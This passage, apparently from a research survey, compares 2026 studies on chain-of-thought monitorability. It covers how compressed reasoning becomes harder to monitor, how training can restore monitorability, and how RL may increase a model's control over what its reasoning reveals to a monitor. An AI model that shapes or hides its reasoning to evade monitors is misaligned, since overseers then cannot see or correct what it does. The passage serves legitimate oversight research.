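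By contrast, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) lists compression of the chain of thought among three ways its test models had become less monitorable. Additional training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's output improved monitorability in all three cases. The two findings are compatible if a long budget lets a model add text that has little to do with its answer, while strong compression removes text that a monitor needs. Methods other than a length cap can also compress reasoning, so this result does not show that caps make models harder to monitor.

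*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) studies monitorability indirectly, by measuring how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how far it can control what its reasoning shows. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved the ability to solve problems without written reasoning, while RL and training on model-generated data could increase control over what the reasoning shows. The RL finding concerns RL in general and is not evidence that length caps or stale rollouts increase this control.
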